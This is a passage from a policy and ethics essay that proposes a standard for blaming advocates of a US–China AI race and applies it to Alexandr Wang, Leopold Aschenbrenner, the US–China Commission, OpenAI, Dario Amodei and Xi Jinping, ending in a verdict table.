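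A critic can answer that defence has conditions. In law it requires an armed attack, and a rival's AI programme is not one. Moral defence is broader, but anyone who claims it must still have good evidence of a threat and no safer way to meet it. The harm he risks, including harm to bystanders, must also bear some proportion to the threat. A householder may not set fire to the street to fight off a burglar. An unsafe race to superintelligence would endanger bystanders such as Brazil and Kenya as well as China.

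This reply shows that advocates cannot settle the matter by calling the race "defence", but it does not show that they are wrong. An advocate can say that a permanent dictatorship armed with superintelligence would be a disaster for bystanders too, that he has looked for a safer course, and that Beijing would not keep to an agreement. He might be right, and if he is wrong but reasoned carefully and honestly, he has an excuse. The argument from analogy therefore cannot justify condemning race advocacy as a whole. It can support an accusation against a particular speaker who had little evidence for the threat or never considered a safer way to meet it.

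### The adapted standard

No treaty or court has adopted the corrected standard. A speaker deserves blame for what he says about the AI race if he meets all four of these conditions.

1. *Dangerous request.* He urges a specific course that puts many people at risk of grave harm, such as dropping an important safety check, attacking a rival or breaking off talks.
2. *Knowledge.* He knows of the danger, or would know of it if he had taken the care that someone in his position should take.
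3. *Influence.* He has reason to think that his words will make the course more likely.
4. *No adequate defence.* He lacks honest and reasonable grounds for believing that the course is needed to prevent a comparable harm and that no safer course would do.

The remaining requirements affect how much blame a speaker deserves. A speaker who wants the harm is more blameworthy than one who knowingly risks it, who is more blameworthy than one who is careless. High office makes carelessness harder to excuse. Deception increases the blame in each case, and it is also wrong by itself. The grounds for blaming arms promoters (false alarm, concealed sponsorship and sabotage of negotiations) therefore still apply to someone who lies about China only to win a subsidy that endangers nobody.

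Suppose an executive asks Congress to abolish a rule that requires developers to test models for their ability to make biological weapons. His safety staff have told him that the tests recently found a serious problem. He says that China will overtake America if the rule stays, although he has not tried to find out whether the rule slows his company down. He meets all four conditions. A second executive might make the same request in almost the same words after his staff have shown him that the tests are unreliable and that a cheaper method would catch more. He does not meet the first condition, because he is not asking for anything dangerous.

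A campaigner for a pause who knows that only careful developers would stop needs a defence under the fourth condition too.

The fourth condition is the standard's weakest point. Reasonable people disagree about what Beijing would do with superintelligence and whether it would keep an agreement, so in many cases nobody will be able to show that a speaker's grounds were unreasonable. The critic should then say only that the speaker is mistaken. Some sincere advocates will escape blame even if their advice turns out to be disastrous. But sincerity alone isn't enough, because people can stay sincere by refusing to read anything that might change their minds. Someone whose wealth depends on a conclusion has more reason than most to check it.

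### The charge of propaganda as a political weapon

Any standard that lets people accuse their opponents of endangering the world will attract people who want to win an argument, and the history of war propaganda law supports this worry. According to Aswad, who draws on Kearney's account of the debates, the Soviet delegates to the Covenant negotiations attacked the American press and government as the "nerve center" of dangerous international propaganda. The delegates hardly ever discussed restricting what states said. Each bloc could see propaganda in the other's newspapers, and both were probably right to some extent.

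National laws have the same bias. Colombia told the UN Human Rights Committee that its offence of incitement to war covers conduct meant to provoke a war against Colombia. Russia reported in 2019 that it had a law against calls for aggressive war, as Aswad also notes. Less than three years later it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the law evidently did not stop state television from defending the invasion.

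A more recent American case involves supporters of AI regulation. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on a panel at the Capitol and called for more international cooperation on AI. Doug Kelly runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta. According to Transformer, he said there was a coordinated Chinese propaganda push to convince Americans to stop building data centres. He said lawmakers like Sanders who called for more regulation were "walking right into it".

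Kelly did not accuse Sanders of promoting war, but he too judged a proposal by who might welcome it. China may well spread propaganda against American data centres. That would be a good reason to expose the accounts that spread it, but it would not show that Sanders's proposal was bad. The same reasoning could count against Kelly's side, because American limits on chip exports help Chinese chipmakers who want to replace Nvidia in their home market. Yet nobody would infer that the senators who support the limits have fallen for Chinese propaganda.

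Under the adapted standard, Kelly would have to say what grave danger Sanders's proposal creates and show that Sanders knew or should have known of it. Kelly might argue that regulation would give China a decisive lead, and that a senator has advisers who could tell him so. Sanders could answer that argument, but a charge of being useful to Beijing is much harder to answer, because defending cooperation with China seems to confirm it.

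Critics of the race can also misuse the standard. Calling an advocate a war propagandist makes his advocacy sound as serious as an international wrong without showing that he supports an unlawful war. A critic who thinks an executive has been reckless should use that word, quote the passage he objects to, and say what the executive knew at the time. These are the parts of the precision requirement that still matter outside court, and they make it harder to blame a whole movement at once.

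### Whether blame can silence

Mill doubted that legal freedom to speak was always enough. In *On Liberty* (1859), he feared the pressure of opinion as well as the power of the state, so his concern applies to moral blame even though blame seems milder than law. One of his worries, as the Victorian Web summarises it, was that people who face social penalties will "trim their beliefs to suit the existing orthodoxies", so that true ideas never come up. A researcher who finds that a Chinese laboratory has taken the lead might leave this out of her report if her colleagues call everyone who says such things a warmonger.

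Others think this asks too much of the audience. New Ideal's *Free Speech as a Right and a Way of Life*, from the Ayn Rand Institute, argues that free speech gives nobody a claim to the continued company or money of people who find his opinions evil. No one has a right to a seat on a federal commission, but a country can respect everyone's rights and still frighten its analysts into saying what their colleagues want to hear.

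Godfrey-Smith's account helps more because it treats the matter as one of degree. He describes a range from respectfully offering someone reasons to threatening him or using the law against him, with hostile speech and economic pressure in between. He would also extend Scanlon's concern for listeners beyond the state to institutional rules and social norms. In 2015, for example, more than 3,000 people signed a petition against a lecture by the feminist Germaine Greer at Cardiff University because of her views on transgender people, though she spoke anyway. The petition asked the university to keep an audience from hearing her, whereas people who wrote that she was wrong were giving reasons.

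A detailed article explaining why an executive's testimony was reckless is also at the mild end of the range, even if it embarrasses him badly. Asking a conference to withdraw his invitation goes further. A large customer who threatens to cancel its contracts unless he stops talking about China is interfering with his speech, even though no law is involved. Much depends on who is speaking, since a call for an executive to lose his job is an opinion when it comes from a student but close to a threat when it comes from a major shareholder. In a blog post, the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright regards a demand for an academic's dismissal as ordinary free speech unless the university might actually carry it out. Godfrey-Smith replies that such a demand is an attempt to interfere if the person making it has any likely influence.

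Law is still more dangerous than moral criticism in one respect, because a foreign government can use a legal ban to justify its own censorship much more easily than it can use a critic's article. When the EU banned RT, according to Aswad, UN and regional experts on free expression warned that Russia would cite the ban to justify more censorship. Aswad also cites the legal scholar Igor Popović, who suggested that the EU could have labelled the broadcasts as propaganda instead of banning them. But a label can also do harm if officials apply it loosely. For this reason, Godfrey-Smith objects to treating misinformation as a disease, arguing that the authorities are "groping forward" on hard questions like everyone else.

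Blame will not silence a president or the head of a large AI company, who can answer from a bigger platform than any critic has, but it may easily silence a junior analyst, or a Chinese-born scientist who favours cooperation and fears being called an agent of Beijing. Critics should therefore be slower to blame people with little power. The adapted standard already supports this, because such people have less influence and fewer ways to check their claims.

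In most cases, people should answer an advocate's false claim before they blame him for making it. Howard notes in *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech* that the usual advice to meet dangerous speech with more speech leaves out who has to speak, what they must do and why anyone may demand it of them. Few people know enough about Chinese AI to correct a false claim in Congress, and some of them depend on government grants or visas, so it would be unfair to leave the task to them alone. Officials with access to intelligence, and executives who know that a competitor's claim is wrong, run less risk by saying so. If the advocate has heard a good answer and repeats the claim unchanged, the case for blaming him is stronger because he can no longer say that nobody told him.

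## Four race advocates judged by the adapted standard

The adapted standard has four conditions: a dangerous request, knowledge of the danger, influence, and no adequate defence. Outsiders have only some of the evidence needed to apply them to particular people. The four texts judged here came from an executive, an essayist, a federal commission and a company, and appeared between June 2024 and March 2025. None of the four advocates expressed a wish for war or an accident, and no public evidence suggests that any of them wanted either. Outsiders cannot know what they privately wanted, so the most serious finding available is recklessness.

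### Alexandr Wang's advertisement

On January 21, 2025, the day after the presidential inauguration, Wang told President Trump in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that America must win the AI war. A code on the page linked to Scale AI's letter *Win the AI War*, which Wang addressed to the president and planned to share with leaders in Congress and the technology industry.

He asked the government to outspend China on putting AI to use and to move its own AI money from algorithms to computing power and data. He also asked it to review regulations that might hold back an AI workforce, make every federal agency ready for AI by 2027, and produce the cheapest energy in the world. His last request was for "safety without stifling innovation", by which he meant rules for particular uses of AI and federal standards for testing the most advanced models. He did not mention negotiating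 with Beijing.

Wang's main evidence was that the Chinese government outspends the American one about ten to one on AI "implementation and adoption". He gave no source in the letter. According to Transformer, he had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The two figures may measure different things, but the letter gives too little detail to tell. His claim that Chinese models were no longer more than a year behind had better support. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before, and late in 2026 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* still put the gap at only about six and a half months.

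None of the five requests is dangerous in the sense the standard requires, and one would increase safety testing. A critic would find stronger evidence in what Wang said in an interview about the advertisement. "Safety is not the number one goal," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*. "Leadership is the number one goal." In the same interview he said the country needed standards to prevent major harms, so he ranked safety below leadership but did not dismiss it. The ranking would matter if the two goals conflicted and he asked officials to give up a safety rule, which he did not do here.

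He held no office but had unusual access. He attended the inauguration and told Albergotti that he had talked with several incoming cabinet secretaries that weekend. Some of his ideas reappeared in the AI Action Plan that July, but many other companies had asked for the same things, so nobody outside the White House can say whether his letter made a difference. Scale sold data and testing services to AI companies and the Defense Department. He described that business to the president in the letter, so unlike Shearer, he did not conceal his interest.

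It is less clear what he knew about the danger in January. By March, when he and his co-authors published "Superintelligence Strategy", he understood the security dilemma as well as his critics did. "Superintelligence Strategy" warned about sabotage and argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI. The paper was probably under way when the advertisement ran, but he may not yet have reached its conclusions. He could also sign the paper without retracting the letter, because the paper also recommended competing with China in chips and military AI.

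Wang defended the letter that May in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published as *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). He said that the Communist Party had described AI in plans from 2017 and 2018 as a way to leapfrog Western defences, and that the Chinese military had signed more than 81 contracts with AI companies in the previous year. The plans and contracts are evidence that China wants to use AI in its armed forces, which few people doubt, but they do not show that China was trying to build AGI, and Wang did not say they did. He also praised the international network of government AI safety institutes, whose testing work he thought the United States should lead.

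Wang deserves criticism for calling a technology policy a war in a message to the commander-in-chief, and for giving a striking ten-to-one figure without a source. On the public evidence, he does not deserve blame, because he did not ask for anything gravely dangerous. He would deserve blame if records showed that he knew the figure was false, because he would then have raised a false alarm.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

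Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He held no public office and wrote for the general public, chiefly readers in Silicon Valley and Washington. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would decide the military balance. He drew a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in a hundred hours and lost 292 people. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might give as great an advantage, and might even let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

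He therefore wanted American laboratories to keep out Chinese spies, build their computing clusters in the United States and work with the military. In the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "IV. The Project", he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would take charge of building AGI, and said that sooner would be better.

His evidence about China is much more detailed than Wang's. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that Beijing could afford the difference. He added that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and that it could easily steal the laboratories' secrets. All of this evidence concerns China's capabilities, and he wrote, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He expected a great effort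 "if and when" the Party woke up to AGI, and recommended assuming that it would. He said when he was guessing, and he kept capability separate from intention, a distinction the Admiralty failed to make in 1909.

Aschenbrenner's own writing shows that he knew about the danger. He wrote that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous" and that AGI might well arrive during a world war. He also thought that if the United States were only two months ahead, it would race on without any margin for safety.

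His case therefore depends on the defence. He argued that a lead of about two years would let the United States stop for six months at a critical moment, or spend much of its computing power on making AI controllable. Hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him, and he gave one of his better arguments for this in a footnote. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a side that cheated would gain everything, so neither could rely on the treaty. He proposed instead to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits and leave the Chinese government alone, and China would give up building superintelligence.

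The weak point is the timing of the offer. A government has its strongest reason to attack when it is about to lose everything. If a few months decide the contest, a treaty looks hopeless, but the race is also at its most dangerous. Aschenbrenner acknowledged the risk of "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage, but expected Beijing to accept the deal because it would have no other option. No one knows whether a nuclear power would think so calmly.

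The essay itself might also alert China. In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant?*, Hanania replied that a China focused on AI makes things worse, whatever one believes about how hard AI is to control. He added that if the control problem could not be solved quickly and Beijing paid no attention to AI, America could slow down by itself. Aschenbrenner's answer is already in the essay, where he expects enormous revenues and trillion-dollar computing clusters to alert the Party anyway. That is plausible, and it makes his own contribution to Chinese suspicion small.

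He described his main claim about the government project as "not normative, but descriptive". That is true of his forecast that Washington would step in, but not of his statement that the United States "must win" or his preference for an early start. His influence is disputed. *La nueva Guerra Fría y la impunidad de las élites tecnológicas*, an opinion article in la diaria, calls the essay a founding text of Silicon Valley's growing consensus on a new Cold War, though nobody has traced a particular government decision to it. According to Transformer, he later started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centres, but this does not establish why he wrote the essay. He is not known to have withdrawn the argument.

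Aschenbrenner knew the danger and probably expected to be heard, but he also gave honest reasons for thinking the course he urged was the safest. The fairest complaint is that he gave up on treaties too quickly. He compared them with climate agreements in a single parenthesis and did not ask whether the two governments might verify a narrower agreement, such as a limit on the largest training runs. He may well be mistaken, and can be criticized for it, but the present evidence hardly justifies blaming him.

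### The US–China Commission's Manhattan Project

Congress created the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on how economic relations with China affect national security. Leaders of both parties appoint its members. In its annual report of November 19, 2024, the Commission made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The Commission also recommended long-term funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI items a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military supply, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

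The Commission gave little evidence for its proposal. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its finding that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, but that finding was about advanced technologies in general. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* says that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report, and that the passage reads like an insertion. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by a freelance journalist, calls the evidence "threadbare". Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, notes that the Commission also gave no specific investment strategy.

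The recommendation set no safety conditions and did not mention talks with Beijing. This is the clearest difference from Aschenbrenner, who also expected a government project but wanted it partly so that somebody accountable could decide when to slow down. The Commission could have made that argument but did not. One member, Jacob Helberg, defended the recommendation to Reuters by saying that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defence contractor that sells AI. History supports him to some extent, and his point is a reason to want AGI first, but it does not show that China was trying to get it or that a race was the safest response.

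The request is arguably dangerous, because openly announcing a race to AGI encourages a rival to start one, and the Commission did not ask for any safeguards for the programme. A defender can say that Congress would have added safety rules while drafting the law, and that a government laboratory might be safer than several competing companies. Both are possible, but an adviser who leaves safety to others should at least mention it.

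The commissioners should have known of the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. The Commission itself defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", so its members can hardly claim that the risk of losing control never occurred to them. The physicist Max Tegmark responded at the time that "An AGI race is a suicide race" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026).

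The Commission can only advise, but it was advising Congress, which could fund the programme but has not created it. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. No public evidence connects the mission to the Commission's report, and many people in Washington were making the same comparison.

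This is the strongest of the four cases for blame, and the fault is carelessness. The Commission is an official body with time, staff and hearings, yet it asked Congress to enter a dangerous race without showing publicly that China was racing. It also receives classified briefings, which outsiders cannot check. If these contained good evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, the commissioners had a partial defence, though they could have told Congress that such evidence existed without revealing it. Blame is harder still to assign to individual members, because the public does not know who wrote the passage, who questioned it, or what each of them had read.

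### OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan

In March 2025 OpenAI sent a signed submission in response to the White House's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI argued that Trump's policies could keep democratic American AI ahead of "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let developers train models on copyrighted work. It also asked that companies be given relief from state AI laws in return for working voluntarily with a federal body on safety and security. OpenAI pointed to DeepSeek as proof that the American lead was narrow. It proposed winning other countries over to American AI but did not propose negotiations with Beijing.

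These requests need separate judgements. More data centres would be expensive, and looser copyright rules might be unfair to authors, but neither exposes many people to grave harm by itself. The request about state laws is more serious. Most state proposals at the time concerned matters such as discrimination and faked images, but a few would have required tests or safety plans for the most powerful models. If the federal arrangement had been as strict, removing these rules would have reduced safety only slightly. But it was to be voluntary, so a company could have declined to take part just when its model looked dangerous. It is therefore disputed whether the request was dangerous.

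OpenAI knew more about its own models than any regulator did, so it cannot plead ignorance of the technology. But outsiders cannot tell whether its staff had checked how much the state laws would slow the company down, or whether they had raised concerns about losing those laws. Those facts distinguished the two executives who asked Congress to abolish the same testing rule. OpenAI had a reason to check because it stood to gain from almost everything it asked for.

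An older story may be more damaging. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". If Altman had no good source for the claim, he raised a false alarm of the kind the League's critics described, to officials who could have acted on it. But only one unnamed official is quoted calling it a sales pitch, and it is not known what Altman had heard or whether he believed it. The story also doesn't show what OpenAI's staff believed eight years later.

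On present evidence, OpenAI does not deserve blame for most of its submission, which can be answered with ordinary argument. It would deserve blame for the part about state laws if internal records showed that it expected the laws to catch real dangers and had not examined whether China would benefit from them. A memo showing that the laws duplicated stricter federal tests would clear OpenAI of blame for that part.

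### Whether Dario Amodei's later restraint changes the judgement

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for years that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI. In an October 2024 essay, he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. According to Transformer, authoritarian states would then have to choose between becoming democratic in exchange for AI's benefits and facing a stronger military. Three months later, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made export controls "even more existentially important". Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic has also written that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI".

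Then in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He said AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer.

Blame depends on what a speaker did and knew at the time, so later restraint cannot remove it. But what he does later can be evidence about the earlier speech. Amodei's main defence was that a lead would give careful developers time, and listeners in 2024 could not know whether he would use that time carefully. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The delay makes his defence somewhat easier to believe, but it is short, and the public has only his word for the reason.

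Amodei has not changed his mind about China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which sets out principles for legislation, still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He now wants government-backed independent testers to be able to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. These proposals add a limit on speed to his earlier position but leave the contest with China in place.

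Critics doubt that the two parts fit together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this leads other companies to race too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination, and how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. These questions apply equally to the 2024 essay. Amodei's stated concern was the nature of the Chinese state, which he called autocratic and "a high-tech surveillance state", as quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*. That is a good reason to fear what Beijing would do with superintelligence, but it does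 not show how soon Beijing might have it.

Under the standard, Amodei's earlier advocacy was less dangerous in one respect than a campaign against safety rules would have been. He asked for limits on China's chips, and he had supported regulation in the Senate in 2023. The chip controls may still have pushed China towards a race, and the entente was openly a plan to gain power over China. He clearly knew about the risks of AI, and he had a lot of influence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. On the evidence so far, he has a serious but incomplete defence, much like Aschenbrenner's. He could strengthen it by answering Bauschard's question about China's reaction.

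The same reasoning applies to Altman, who, according to Common Dreams, endorsed the September essay within an hour. Agreeing with someone is easy, and his endorsement is almost no evidence about OpenAI's March 2025 submission.

### Xi Jinping and Gao Wen

President Xi made his 2018 call to occupy "the high ground" in AI at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body. The computer scientist Gao Wen, who called AI a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition, lectured the leaders there. Both used language at least as competitive as most of Wang's letter, though neither spoke of a war.

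Xi asked for research, talent and industrial strength. At the same session he told officials to study the potential risks of AI and to keep it safe and controllable. He did not ask them to drop a safety rule, attack a rival or refuse talks, so as far as the public record goes, he made no dangerous request. He had more influence than anyone else considered here, because he could order what he recommended. Outsiders don't know what he knew about the danger of a race, because the Party does not publish its internal debates. He spoke four years before the American chip controls of 2022, so he could not cite them as his reason, but he could say that the United States was already far ahead and that a large country may want to catch up.

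Gao had expertise and access but no power to decide. His phrase describes a rivalry, and in the quoted passage he asks for nothing that would make it more dangerous. Neither Xi nor Gao deserves blame for this language alone, and a critic who blames either of them for it, or Wang for his slogan, must blame all three. A mild verdict on Xi is less secure than the same verdict on Wang, because American advocates testify, give interviews and sometimes leave records that a court or a journalist can obtain, while an order from Xi to start a secret AGI programme might stay hidden for decades.

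### What proof about China's aims would change

Reliable documents showing what China was doing when these people spoke would establish who was right. They would affect blame only to the extent that they showed what each speaker had reason to believe at the time, because someone who guesses correctly without evidence is lucky.

The judgement of Wang would change little whether or not China proved to have an AGI programme. China was plainly competing in commercial and military AI, which is enough to support most of his requests. Proof that it had no AGI programme would not contradict anything in his letter, and his alarm would look restrained if it did have one.

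The judgment of the Commission depends far more on whether China was racing in November 2024 and what the commissioners knew. If China was racing and the commissioners had learned this in a classified briefing, they were responding to a real threat, and their remaining fault would be their silence about safety. If China was racing but they did not know it, they were right but careless. If China was not racing, they asked Congress to start a race that they believed was already under way.

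Aschenbrenner wrote as though the Party had not yet woken up to AI, so evidence that China was not racing in June 2024 would support his description. It would also strengthen Hanania's objection, because Aschenbrenner would have risked provoking a rival that was not yet racing. Evidence of a secret programme would remove most of that objection and make Aschenbrenner's dismissal of treaties more reasonable. Amodei wanted to keep chips from a state that might misuse AI, so he did not need a Chinese crash programme to justify caution, but his urgency would be harder to defend without one.

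OpenAI's submission relies more on commercial competition than on AGI, and its requests about data centres and copyright would have to be judged on other grounds. The request about state laws would be easier to excuse if a rival was about to overtake America and the laws really slowed American companies. Altman's reported 2017 claim differs because it was a statement of fact. Proof that China had a programme then would largely answer the charge that he raised a false alarm. If it were proved that China had none, it would still be unclear whether he had lied or trusted a bad source.

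The most important evidence in Xi's case would be proof that he had approved a programme to race. He could not then claim ignorance of it, and he would have spoken of ordinary development while taking the course that critics fear. He would need the same defence as the Americans, including evidence that no safer course was available. If there was no such programme, his words were about industrial ambition, as they appear to be.

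| Speaker | Known | Disputed | Unknown from outside | Verdict on present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang | Asked for spending, energy and testing; had access to the new administration | His spending figures | What he understood in January 2025 about provoking China | Criticism for wording and an unsourced figure, no blame |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Knew the danger and said he was guessing about China | Whether a lead is safer than a treaty; his influence | Whether the essay alarmed Beijing | Criticism for dismissing treaties quickly, no clear blame |
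| US–China Commission | Asked Congress for a race to AGI without a safety condition | Whether a state programme would be safer than private ones | Classified evidence; each member's part | Blame for carelessness, unless it had undisclosed evidence |
| OpenAI | Asked for relief from state laws and offered voluntary cooperation | Whether the change would have reduced safety | What its staff knew about the effect of those laws | No blame for most requests; open on state laws |
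| Dario Amodei | Wanted to hold China back, and later to slow AI too | Whether the lead he wants would provoke China | How far he would give up that lead for safety | Serious but incomplete defence; later restraint supports it a little |
| Xi Jinping | Urged China to lead in core AI technologies; told officials to control risks | Whether China is racing to AGI | Secret orders and internal advice | No blame for the words alone, with less confidence than for Wang |
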